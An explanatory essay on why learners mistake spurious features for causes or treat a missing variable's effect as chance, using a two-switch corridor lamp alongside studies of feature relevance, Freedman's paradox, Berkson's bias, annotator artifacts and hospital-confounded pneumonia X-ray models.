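# Relevant and irrelevant variables in learning: why a model can mistake a spurious feature for a cause, or a missing one for chance

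## What makes a variable relevant, irrelevant or causal

A learner is anything that uses past cases to predict an outcome, such as a regression, a neural network or a pigeon in a laboratory box. It predicts from the variables it can observe, which are properties of each case, and it can make two opposite errors. It can give weight to a variable that has no effect on the outcome. It can also lack a variable that does have an effect, and then an outcome that follows a strict rule looks like chance. Both errors can happen at once, because when the right variable is missing, a wrong one may be the best predictor left.

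### A lamp with two switches

A corridor lamp can show both errors. Switch A is at one end of the corridor and switch B is at the other. Each is up half the time, independently of the other. The lamp is on exactly when the switches differ, so a person at either end can change it. A radio, R, in the next room is on half the time and has no connection to the lamp or the switches.

Suppose a tenant wants to predict whether the lamp is on and records each evening on one line of a notebook. The lamp is the outcome. The switches and the radio are features, the variables a learner can use to predict the outcome. The evenings in the notebook form the training sample. The population is every kind of evening that could occur in the corridor, each in proportion to how often it occurs, and a good prediction has to hold there. A pattern in the sample may not hold in the population. In a notebook of four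 evenings, there is one chance in sixteen that the radio was on exactly when the lamp was, and the tenant could not tell from the notebook that the match was an accident.

A conditional probability is a share within a subgroup of cases. P(on | A up), the probability that the lamp is on given that A is up, is the share of A-up evenings on which the lamp is on. It equals 1/2, because B is down on half of those evenings. The lamp is also on for 1/2 of all evenings, so knowing A's position alone doesn't help predict whether it is on, and neither does knowing B's alone. The two positions together determine whether the lamp is on. For example, P(on | A up, B down) = 1 and P(on | A up, B up) = 0. A tenant who checks the features one at a time therefore cannot tell a switch from the radio.

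### Strong and weak relevance

This makes relevance hard to define. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, tried four definitions on a puzzle with the lamp's structure. In corridor terms, its features are switch A, switch B, the radio, and inverted copies of B and the radio. One definition counts a feature as relevant if its value, taken alone, changes the probability of the outcome. By that test, no feature is relevant. A looser definition counts a feature as relevant if its value changes the joint probability of the outcome and all the other features. By that test, every feature is relevant, even the radio, because learning any feature's value rules out four of the eight possible cases. The remaining two definitions select only A and exclude B because its inverted copy provides the same information.

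John and colleagues concluded that two degrees of relevance are needed. Here, X is a feature, S is the set of all the other features, and Y is an outcome.

- X is strongly relevant if P(Y = y | X = x, S = s) differs from P(Y = y | S = s) for some values that can occur together.
- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but there is some subset S′ of S for which P(Y = y | X = x, S′ = s′) differs from P(Y = y | S′ = s′), again for values that can occur together.
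- X is irrelevant if it is neither.

Dropping a strongly relevant feature always reduces accuracy. A weakly relevant feature can help, depending on which other features the learner has, and an irrelevant feature never helps.

Both switches pass the strong test. If the tenant knows that B is down and the radio is on, the probability of light is 1/2, and learning that A is up raises it to 1. The same argument applies to B. For the radio, the probability of light is 1/2 given no other features, A alone, or B alone, and either 0 or 1 given both switches. Learning whether the radio is on doesn't change the probability in any of these four cases, which cover every set of other features, so R is irrelevant.

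Now suppose the landlord fits a small pilot light beside switch B that glows exactly when B is up. Turney's *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* also adds a copy of an existing feature, to show that a feature can be both relevant and redundant. Given A and the pilot light, B's position adds no information about the lamp, so B is no longer strongly relevant. Given A alone, B's position still moves the probability that the lamp is on from 1/2 to 0 or 1, so B is weakly relevant, and the pilot light is weakly relevant for the same reason. A has no copy and stays strongly relevant. The wiring hasn't changed and B still works the lamp, but a learner could now predict the lamp from A and the pilot light without looking at B.

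Information theory offers another way to write the strong test. According to *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021), a feature is strongly relevant when it shares some information with the outcome beyond what all the other features supply. Before the pilot light is added, switch A supplies one bit of such information and the radio supplies none. The same paper notes that the weak test is hard to apply in practice because it requires checking every subset of the features. Testing the radio took only four subsets, but with thirty features, testing each one would take more than 500 million.

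These definitions concern probabilities in the population, but a learner has only a sample. John and colleagues mention an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features sufficient to determine every label in the training data. If the data are medical records that include social security numbers, the algorithm will select that number alone, since no two patients share one. The number perfectly determines the labels of the patients in the training data but doesn't help predict those of new patients.

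They also found that learners can mistake a spurious feature for a cause in more ordinary data. In one artificial problem, the outcome depends on four yes/no features, a fifth is random, and a sixth matches the outcome 75% of the time. ID3, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by choosing one feature at a time, puts the 75% feature at the top of the tree and uses the random one further down. Without the 75% feature, ID3 finds the correct tree. So a feature can meet the definition of relevance and still lead the learner to a worse rule.

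Backward elimination, the remedy they tested, starts with all the features and drops them one by one, checking accuracy on held-out parts of the training data. It cut the error on that problem from 18.8% to zero. It also eliminated the error on a problem equivalent to a lamp with five switches and five radios, where the error had been 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy changed significantly only on these two artificial problems. On real data, such as credit applications and votes in Congress, the main gain was a smaller tree.

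### Prediction and cause

Under these definitions, a relevant variable need not be a cause. The pilot light beside switch B is exactly as relevant as B, even though tampering with it would not affect the lamp. A clearer example is the strip of light that shows under a door when the corridor lamp is on. It predicts the lamp perfectly, while neither switch predicts it alone.

When the learner has the strip of light in the tenant's notebook, neither switch is indispensable. The strip isn't indispensable either if the learner has both switches. The table gives the result for four lists of features.

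| Features on the list | Strongly relevant | Weakly relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, radio | A, B | none | radio |
| A, B, pilot light, radio | A | B, pilot light | radio |
| A, B, light under the door, radio | none | A, B, light under the door | radio |
| A, radio | none | none | A, radio |

In the third row, the two causes of the light drop to the same rank as a symptom of it. In the last row, where B is missing, switch A meets the definition of irrelevance even though it works. It is therefore safest to call a feature irrelevant only if, like the radio, it would not help no matter what else the learner knew. A is relevant in the population even when a particular learner cannot use it.

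Intervention distinguishes the switches from the strip of light. To intervene is to set a variable's value from outside and leave the rest of the mechanism alone. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a popular view that a relationship is causal if intervening on one variable changes the other. Laying a rolled towel along the bottom of the door darkens the strip but doesn't change the lamp. In the undisturbed corridor, P(on | strip dark) is 0, but on evenings when someone darkens the strip with a towel, the lamp is still on half the time. Flipping switch A, however, always changes the lamp. A and B are causal variables, the strip and the pilot light are only predictive, and the radio is neither.

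Observed frequencies need not show any of this, as the lamp example illustrates. The notebook contains four equally common combinations of A, B and the lamp: both switches down and the lamp off, both up and the lamp off, and the two in which one switch is up and the lamp is on. In these records, any two of the three variables are independent, and any two determine the third. "Switch A is up exactly when B and the lamp differ" therefore fits the records as well as the true account does, and a reader given the three columns without labels could not tell which was the lamp. More records would not help, but unscrewing the bulb would, because it turns the lamp off without moving the switches.

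Experiments can also miss a cause if they average over another variable that its effect depends on. *Association Is Not Causation*, a chapter of a data-science textbook, calls randomised controlled experiments the most reliable way to infer causation from data, and warns that without randomisation the inference rests on assumptions that are often difficult or impossible to verify. That is sound general advice, but randomisation alone doesn't prevent this error. If a coin decides the position of A each evening and the experimenter ignores B, the lamp will come on as often with A up as with A down. The average effect of A is zero, even though moving A always changes whether the lamp is on. The effect appears only when the experimenter also records B.

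Most machine-learning models are worse off than the tenant because they learn from what Bell and Wang call a static snapshot of the world, in which nobody can go back and flip anything. Researchers disagree about how much causal structure an algorithm could recover from such data. Bell and Wang quote one group that thinks recovery is possible in principle and a statistician who considers it a "hopeless task". The symmetry of the lamp shows that a model can predict well without having found the cause. It doesn't show that recovery is hopeless in general, because other systems produce less symmetrical data and outside knowledge can rule out some explanations.

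### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the outcome that does not come from the feature's effect on the outcome. The strip of light is one example, and a run of evenings on which the radio happened to match the lamp would be another. The term dates back to at least an 1897 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, according to the entry *Spurious Correlation* in the International Encyclopedia of Statistical Science. According to Aldrich's *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (1995), Pearson and his younger colleague G. Udny Yule developed the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians used for the next century.

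Pearson's original case of spurious correlation involved ratios. If three bone measurements are unrelated, and the first and second are each divided by the third, the two ratios will correlate because they share a divisor. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, gives the correlation as approximately v₃² / √((v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)), where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the standard deviations of the measurements as fractions of their means. When the three are equal, this comes to 0.5, even if someone has grouped the bones at random. Yule added that if the ratios are the independent quantities, the raw measurements will be spuriously correlated instead, so which of the two misleads depends on which quantities the causes act on directly.

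Pearson also applied the word to mixtures. The lecture slide *Pearson's Shock* quotes him on groups that show no "organic correlation" separately but some correlation when pooled. Suppose a lamp and a radio are switched on independently of each other in each of two houses. In one house, each is on nine evenings in ten, and in the other, each is on one evening in ten. Within either house, knowing whether the radio is on doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. But if we pool equal numbers of evenings from both houses, the lamp is on for 82% of the evenings when the radio is on, compared with 50% of all evenings.

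Herbert Simon gave the term "spurious correlation" an explicitly causal reading in 1954. A common check on a suspect correlation is to hold a third variable fixed and see whether the correlation disappears, but it can disappear for opposite reasons. Suppose light from the lamp shows under two doors in the corridor. The two strips of light go on and off together, and the association vanishes once the lamp is held on. This association is spurious, because the lamp lights both strips. The association between "the switches differ" and a strip of light vanishes in the same way, but it is a real effect that passes through the lamp. To distinguish the two cases, we need a causal ordering, a statement of which variables act on which. The encyclopedia illustrates the first case with Jerzy Neyman's invented figures for 50 counties, in which storks seem to bring babies until one accounts for the number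 of women.

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on ordinary tests but fails when a spurious correlation breaks. "The lamp is on when light shows under the door" is a shortcut that fails when the towel blocks the light. Bell and Wang describe the standard example from image recognition, in which a model learns to tell cows from camels by grass and sand and then mistakes a cow on a yellow background for a camel. Neural networks learn such rules readily. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists "shortcut", "spurious correlation", "Clever Hans behaviour" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture) and "confounder" as names that researchers use informally for the same problem. Some researchers dispute whether "spurious" should mean "non-causal".

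There are several explanations for why a learner might rely on the radio or treat the lamp as random. One is that the evenings in the notebook differ from the population, either because of how someone chose them (selection bias) or by luck (sampling noise). *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) names both as sources of spurious correlations. Another is that a variable is missing. Without B, the lamp looks random, and the learner can credit B's effect to anything that correlates with B. Ye and colleagues also point to the learner's preferences, which decide between rules that fit the data equally well and may favour the easier one. Psychologists who study superstition start from reward, which can strengthen whatever an animal happened to be doing when the reward arrived.

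## The view that the sample is at fault

Suppose a tenant records every evening accurately, makes no arithmetic errors and still concludes that the radio predicts the lamp. On one view, the tenant has done nothing wrong. The radio does predict the lamp on the recorded evenings, and the problem is that those evenings differ from the population.

The best argument for this view is that a learner has only its cases to learn from. Suppose tenants in two corridors each keep a notebook about a radio and a lamp. In one corridor, someone has wired the radio to the lamp. In the other, the two are unconnected but happen to go together on the odd selection of evenings recorded. If the notebooks match line for line, any learner that uses only the notebook must reach the same conclusion about both corridors, and that conclusion will be false for one of them. To avoid the error, a tenant needs records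 from different evenings or some knowledge of how these evenings came to be recorded.

### Coincidence

Luck alone can produce a misleading notebook, and the more features the tenant records, the less luck it takes. Suppose the building has 1,000 radios, each on half the time and all unconnected to the lamp and to one another. On any evening, a given radio agrees with the lamp with probability 1/2, so it agrees on all of n evenings with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that every one of m radios fails to do so is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵐ. The chance that at least one radio matches the lamp every time is therefore

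1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵐ.

After ten evenings, a single radio has one chance in 1,024 of a perfect record by luck. With 1,000 radios, the chance that at least one has a perfect record by luck is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. After twenty evenings, the chance is below one in a million for a single radio and about 0.1% for at least one of the 1,000.

Perfect coincidences therefore quickly become unlikely as the number of evenings grows. The chance of one among m radios over n evenings is at most m × 2⁻ⁿ, so 17 evenings are enough to keep it below 1% with 1,000 radios. With a million radios, it takes only ten more evenings, 27 in total.

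Only some learning algorithms come close to this rate. In 1988, Nick Littlestone published Winnow, an algorithm that raises or lowers the weights of features by multiplication after a mistake. If the outcome is "yes" whenever at least one of k particular features is present, the number of mistakes Winnow makes grows no faster than k times the logarithm of the total number of features. In 2004, Andrew Ng showed a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes. With a penalty on the absolute sizes of its weights, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, the number of examples can grow at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. So a notebook that is long enough for one learner may be too short for another, which is a problem for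 the view that the sample alone is at fault.

Most learners also accept imperfect predictors, and imperfect coincidences are more likely to persist as the sample grows. With 1,000 radios and fifty evenings, a perfect match is practically impossible, but there is a 73% chance that at least one radio agrees with the lamp on 36 or more evenings.

The statistician David Freedman showed in 1983 how ordinary regression can turn such coincidences into an apparently well-supported model. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, then treated one column as the outcome and the other fifty as predictors. No predictor had anything to do with the outcome. He fitted a regression with all fifty, kept the ones that looked promising, and fitted a second regression to the same data using only those. Freedman did this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, reran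 the experiment 1,000 times, keeping each predictor whose p-value in the first regression was below 0.25. (A p-value is the chance of seeing an association at least that strong if there is really none.)

| Average over 1,000 runs | All 50 predictors | Only the predictors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

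In the first regression, fifty predictors can fit about half the variation in 100 rows of pure noise. The F statistic compares the explained variation per predictor with the unexplained variation per residual degree of freedom, and it is close to 1, as expected when no predictor matters. About a quarter of the predictors, twelve or thirteen, then pass the screen by luck. A second regression on these alone still explains more than half of what all fifty did, so the F statistic triples and the p-value falls well below the usual 5% threshold. That p-value would be correct if the analyst had picked these predictors before seeing the data.

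Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, quote Freedman's summary that uncritical use of standard methods in such conditions will "lead to models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". They ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 unrelated predictors, using stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors according to their p-values. When it selected a predictor, the 95% confidence interval for that predictor's effect contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time.

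Stepwise selection also distorted estimates of real but weak effects. In a further simulation, one predictor had a true effect of 0.05, but its average estimate was 0.168 because stepwise selection tended to keep it only in samples that exaggerated the effect.

Lukacs and colleagues also tried averaging over every possible regression, more than a million of them in the main simulation, giving more weight to the better-supported ones. This brought the coverage of the confidence intervals back to about 95%. The data were just as random, so luck can't be the whole explanation. They blame choosing a single best model from a small sample and drawing conclusions from it alone.

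### Selection

Collecting more cases does not correct a bias in how they are chosen. Suppose the tenant goes out to the corridor and records a visit only when the lamp, the radio or both are on. In the population, the four combinations of lamp and radio are equally common, but the notebook omits the one in which both are off. However many visits it contains, the lamp is always on when the radio is off, and on half the time when the radio is on. A learner trained on these visits would predict that the lamp is on whenever the radio is off, and in the population that prediction would be wrong half the time.

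The general rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. For features x and an outcome y,

P(y | x, kept) = P(y | x) × P(kept | x, y) / P(kept | x).

The last fraction is how often cases with this outcome get into the sample, divided by how often all cases with these features do. For a silent evening with the lamp on, the rule gives 1/2 × 1 / (1/2) = 1, as in the notebook.

If selection depends on the features alone, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the conditional probability does not change. A tenant who goes out only when music is playing learns nothing about silent evenings but gets the right answer for evenings with music. Selection on the outcome alone does change the probability. If the tenant loses half the records of evenings when the lamp was off, the lamp will seem to be on two-thirds of the time. This will be true whether the radio is on or off,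 so the radio still predicts nothing. Selection can make an irrelevant feature predictive only if it depends on the feature and the outcome together.

The features in x must include everything that selection depends on. If the tenant goes out only when switch B is down and does not record B, the lamp will be on exactly when switch A is up, and A will seem to control it alone. But no selection can mislead a learner whose features already determine the outcome. Waiting for light or music therefore misleads the tenant only when a switch is missing from the notebook, because with both switches recorded, every visit the tenant keeps still follows the wiring and the radio adds no information about the lamp.

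Hospitals select people in much the same way. The resulting error is named after Berkson, who described it in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy* (Snoep, Morabia and colleagues, 2014) summarizes his point: two diseases that are independent in the general population may become "spuriously associated" in studies of hospital patients. His example, given in the Catalog of Bias, was gallbladder disease as a possible cause of diabetes. Someone with two illnesses can be admitted for either one, and according to *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies*, the effect comes from the way different admission rates combine.

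Invented figures show how large the effect can be. In a town of 10,000 people, a fifth have gallbladder disease and a fifth have diabetes, independently. That makes 400 people with both, 1,600 with only gallbladder disease, 1,600 with only diabetes and 6,400 with neither. Each disease puts half of the people who have it in hospital, and other causes put a tenth of the whole town there, with all these causes acting independently. The hospital then holds 310 people with both diseases, 880 with each disease alone and 640 with neither. In the town, 20% of people have gallbladder disease, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital, 26% of diabetics and 58% of everyone else have it, so a learner trained on the hospital's records would treat diabetes as a sign that gallbladder disease is unlikely.

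### The habits of the people who write the examples

People often write or choose the examples in language datasets, and their habits can act as a filter even though nobody discards any. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this in *Competency Problems*. They call a task a "competency problem" if no single feature, taken alone, changes the probability of the label. The lamp is a competency problem, since either switch alone leaves the probability of light at 1/2. Gardner and colleagues argue that understanding language is one too. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader does not judge a film review by that word alone.

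They represent an annotator's habits as follows. The annotator draws an example from a source in which the word has no association with the label. If the word appears with label 0, the annotator rejects the example with probability r and draws another. Out of 200 examples containing the word, 100 have label 1 and all of these survive, while only 100 × (1 − r) of the others do. The share of surviving examples with label 1 is therefore

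P(label 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r).

With no bias, this is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if the annotator rejects half of the unwelcome examples, and to 1 if the annotator rejects all of them. The tenant who waits for light or music is an example of r = 1, where a silent radio corresponds to the word.

Gardner and colleagues claim only that the formula approximates the result of many kinds of bias, not that annotators actually work this way. More examples from the same people make the estimate of 1/(2 − r) more precise but don't bring it closer to 1/2. They also make smaller biases detectable. At a threshold of two standard errors, the share of a word's examples with a given label must differ from 1/2 by ten percentage points to be distinguishable from chance if the word appears in 100 examples, but by only one point if it appears in 10,000.

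Gardner and colleagues applied a test of this kind to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three labels: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They made the test stricter because they were checking 28,000 words, which guards against the coincidences in Freedman's experiment. A very large number of words still passed. Some were obvious giveaways, such as "nobody", which was associated with contradiction. Others were ordinary words, such as "for" and "to", which were associated with the "neither" label, and "there" and "near", which were associated with implication.

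To find out whether models pick up these associations, Gardner and colleagues tested a language model trained on SNLI by giving it single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the fifty words that had the strongest statistical association with it to the fifty that had the weakest. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly associated words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for "neither". For another model, trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. They concede that a lone word is an unnatural input, and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

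If the annotators' habits are the cause, producing examples in a different way should weaken the associations, and in one of two cases it did. The researchers examined two datasets in which people had made small changes to existing examples and labelled them afresh. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the edits changed the answer a little less than half the time for a typical word, and almost all the single-word associations fell within the range expected by chance. In a set of film reviews from the website IMDb, every edit reversed the label, and the associations were about as strong as before. This fits the researchers' theory, which recommends reversing the label about half the time. If the label always flips, a word that was associated with one label and stays in the text will become associated with the other.

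Using more annotators helps when their habits differ, because their biases partly cancel out, but it doesn't help with habits they share, such as phrases they all picked up from the same instructions.

A biased sample makes a shortcut available, but whether a model takes it also depends on how the model learns. The annotators' habits change which texts are in the dataset, but a negative review containing "amazing" is still negative. Gardner and colleagues call the difference between the biased and unbiased data a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the probability of the label given the whole input need not. Unlike in the case of the two corridors with identical notebooks, the correct rule can therefore still fit every example in the biased sample, while the single-word rule gets some wrong unless the annotators' bias is total.

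### Tanks and X-rays

The circumstances in which someone collects data can also affect both the label and the appearance of a case. The most famous example is a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did perfectly on held-back photographs, but no better than chance on a new set. Someone then noticed that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

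The tank story is probably untrue, and nobody has found an original source for it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to the early 1990s. In some, the tanks were photographed under clouds, and in others in sunshine. Some versions are about telling American tanks from Russian ones, and the feature the network picks up on may instead be the time of day or how a laboratory developed the film.

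The essay traces the story to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a 1960s conference on early neural network research. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in that decade, but Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their image processing also removed absolute brightness, the clue that many versions of the story depend on.

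In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

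They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone scored 0.861, because more than 90% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Pooling had the same effect in Pearson's mixtures.

A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, which means that much of its combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image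 were enough to identify the hospital without it.

The hospitals differed in many ways, so these results could have had other causes. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on pooled images | AUC in Indiana |
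|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the network did about equally well on the pooled images and the Indiana images. As the hospital became more informative, the network's score rose on the pooled images and fell on the Indiana images. This is good evidence that the way the researchers combined the data caused the error. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the differences between the pooled and Indiana scores were statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

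Zech and colleagues could not fully explain why the hospitals' original pneumonia rates differed so much. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and scans there were also labelled as pneumonia more liberally.

### Real correlations in a perfect sample

In all these cases, the association would be absent or different in a properly collected sample. The main objection to the view is that some misleading associations exist in the population itself. For example, the lamp is associated with the strip of light under the door, and a larger and more carefully chosen sample of ordinary evenings would only confirm this.

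Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. They add that a model relying on such habits of medical practice may do well even at other hospitals. But it could fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube and most need the diagnosis.

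Gardner and colleagues accept a similar point about "amazing". The word may well go with praise in a random sample of real film reviews, so it makes sense to use it when classifying them. They call the word a red herring if the aim is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. Their unbiased source, in which no single word carries information, is a standard for testing that understanding and does not describe the reviews people write.

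Features that, like the radio, have no real association with the outcome may even be rare. *What Is the Right Null Model for Linear Regression?* suggests that in the data economists and sociologists typically use, where a few coarse measurements summarise a huge number of interacting factors, even variables with no substantive connection will seldom have a regression coefficient of exactly zero. The psychologist Paul Meehl had earlier called this background of small, real associations the "crud factor". The essay offers this idea as an intuition, not an established result, and sketches a model that could test it. If it is right, even a perfect sample would contain many associations that are neither accidents nor signs of a direct effect.

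A defender can reply that the researchers sampled the wrong population. That is fair in the chest tube case. If the model is for untreated patients, X-rays of treated patients are a poor sample, and someone could collect better ones. But if the reply applied to every case, we could blame the sample for any failure, because a rule that fails must fail on some kind of case that the sample contained too rarely. The tenant could record every evening in the corridor for fifty years, and the strip of light would still be a perfect predictor if nobody had ever laid a towel along the door.

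## The view that a missing variable is at fault

Suppose the tenant records switch A, the radio and the lamp in a notebook every evening for fifty years, but doesn't know that switch B exists, so the notebook has no column for it. The sample of evenings is perfect, yet the tenant may still decide that the lamp is random or that the radio predicts it. On the view that a missing variable is at fault, both mistakes come from the missing column.

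### How a fixed rule comes to look random

A learner that doesn't observe B can only estimate probabilities that average over B's positions:

P(Y | A) = Σ_b P(Y | A, b) × P(b | A).

The sum runs over the positions b of switch B, and P(b | A) is how often B is in position b given the observed position of A. With A up, the sum is 1 × 1/2 for B down plus 0 × 1/2 for B up, which equals 1/2. It is also 1/2 with A down. The wiring involves no chance, but the lamp looks as random as a coin toss, and switch A seems to do nothing even though it always works.

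The pattern the tenant sees depends on how the neighbours use B. If they leave B up on 90% of evenings, the lamp is on 90% of the time when A is down and 10% of the time when A is up. The tenant would probably conclude that A controls the lamp and that a loose connection interferes one evening in ten. If the neighbours later start leaving B down on 90% of evenings, the pattern will reverse, even though the wiring is the same.

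In information theory, an outcome with probability p has an uncertainty of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome.

| How often B is up | P(on \| A up) | P(on \| A down) | Uncertainty knowing only A | Uncertainty knowing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0 |

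The wiring is the same in every row, but the apparent randomness shrinks as B varies less, and it nearly vanishes when B hardly ever moves. A tenant in the last corridor would have an excellent predictor and little reason to look for another switch.

### How an unconnected radio gets the credit

Suppose the radio matches B on nine visits in ten, whatever the position of A. The lamp is on when A differs from B, so the rule "the lamp is on when A differs from the radio" is right 90% of the time. If the notebook had a column for B, the tenant could find a rule that is always right, and the radio would add nothing to it. Without that column, the radio is the best available substitute for B. It is then a proxy, a variable that a model gives weight to because it correlates with one that was omitted or badly measured.

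How long the proxy keeps working depends on why it matched. If the match was luck, the rule will be right only half the time on new evenings. If instead a neighbour puts B up on her way into the next room and usually turns on the radio there, the match exists in the population, and the radio is a relevant variable for as long as she keeps the habit. The radio still isn't a cause, so a tenant who turns it on will not change the lamp.

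Linear regression gives the same result with exact numbers. Suppose

y = 2x + 3z,

and the learner cannot observe z. It does observe w = z + u, where u is noise. The variables x, z and u are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Since w does not appear in the equation for y, changing w from outside would leave y as it was. But because w is uncorrelated with x, a regression of y on x and w gives w the weight

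Cov(w, y) / Var(w) = 3 Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)) = 3/2.

This weight of 1.5 on w is correct for prediction. With x alone, the unexplained variance of y is 9, and adding w cuts it to 4.5. But w has no effect on y, so it would be a mistake to read the weight as an effect.

More data will not correct that reading. If the variables are normally distributed, the standard error of the weight is about 1.5/√n, where n is the number of cases. The estimate is therefore about 10 standard errors from zero with 100 cases, and about 100 standard errors with 10,000 cases. More data would have exposed Freedman's random predictors, though, because their true weights were zero.

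The general formula takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose y = βx + γz + e, where e is uncorrelated with x, and the learner regresses y on x alone. The slope it finds is Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Replacing y with βx + γz + e gives

slope = [β Var(x) + γ Cov(x, z)] / Var(x) = β + γ × Cov(x, z)/Var(x).

The last term, the omitted-variable bias, is the effect of the missing variable multiplied by the slope from regressing the missing variable on the observed one. With several observed variables, the second factor comes from regressing the missing variable on all of them. For w, the full formula gives 0 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, as before.

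The bias can also hide a real effect, as it did for switch A. If x and z in the example had a correlation of −2/3, the slope on x alone would be 2 − 2 = 0, and x would look useless.

Measuring z badly has a similar effect to leaving it out. The variable w could be a faulty instrument's reading of z, and 1.5 would then underestimate z's effect of 3. The noise also affects the weights of other variables that correlate with z. Suppose x and z now have a correlation of 0.5.

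| What the regression includes | Weight on x | Weight on z or its measurement |
|---|---|---|
| x and z | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| x and the noisy measurement w | 2.86 | 1.29 |
| x alone | 3.50 | none |

Including w removes less than half of the bias in the weight on x, though an analyst who includes it may believe that the regression now controls for z. In the corridor, if a tenant looks at B from a distance and misreads it one time in ten, the resulting column matches B on nine visits in ten. A learner given that column without a label couldn't tell it from the radio's column.

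### Chance or ignorance

Uncertainty is reducible if further information would remove it, and irreducible if nothing would. For a learner that sees only A, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

Var(Y | A) = E[Var(Y | A, B) | A] + Var(E[Y | A, B] | A).

If the learner knew B, the first part would remain and the second would vanish. When the lamp is scored 1 for on and 0 for off, and B is up half the time, the variance is 1/4, and knowing B would remove all of it. If a bad contact randomly keeps the lamp off on 10% of the evenings when it should light, the variance is 0.2475, and 0.045 of it, about 18%, would remain even if the tenant recorded B.

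The learner observes only the total. Suppose a second corridor had no switch B, and a truly random device turned the lamp on half the time. The columns for A and the lamp would follow the same probabilities in both corridors, so a learner could not tell the corridors apart, as with the two matching notebooks. The tenant should expect an error rate of 50% whether the cause is a missing switch or pure chance.

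Machine-learning researchers often call reducible uncertainty "epistemic" and irreducible uncertainty "aleatoric". These labels can mislead, because uncertainty that more records cannot reduce may still be reduced by adding a variable. Recording more evenings would settle whether the lamp is on 50% or 55% of the time with A up, but only a column for B would turn the 50% into 0% or 100%. A learner with many records of A and the lamp could therefore classify all its remaining uncertainty as aleatoric, even though observing B would eliminate it.

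Information beyond the residual error, such as a pattern across evenings, can sometimes suggest that a variable is missing. Last night's entries for A and the lamp show where B was. If B stays put from one evening to the next 90% of the time, a tenant who uses those entries will be right 90% of the time.

Statisticians have turned this idea into formal tests. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) mentions one by Shi and colleagues that checks whether a sequence of decisions has the Markov property, meaning that the past adds nothing to predictions once the present is known. The paper also warns that having this property is not the same as having the information a particular task needs. In the lamp example, if someone resets B by tossing a coin each evening, last night's entries are useless for prediction, so the notebook will pass the test although B is still missing.

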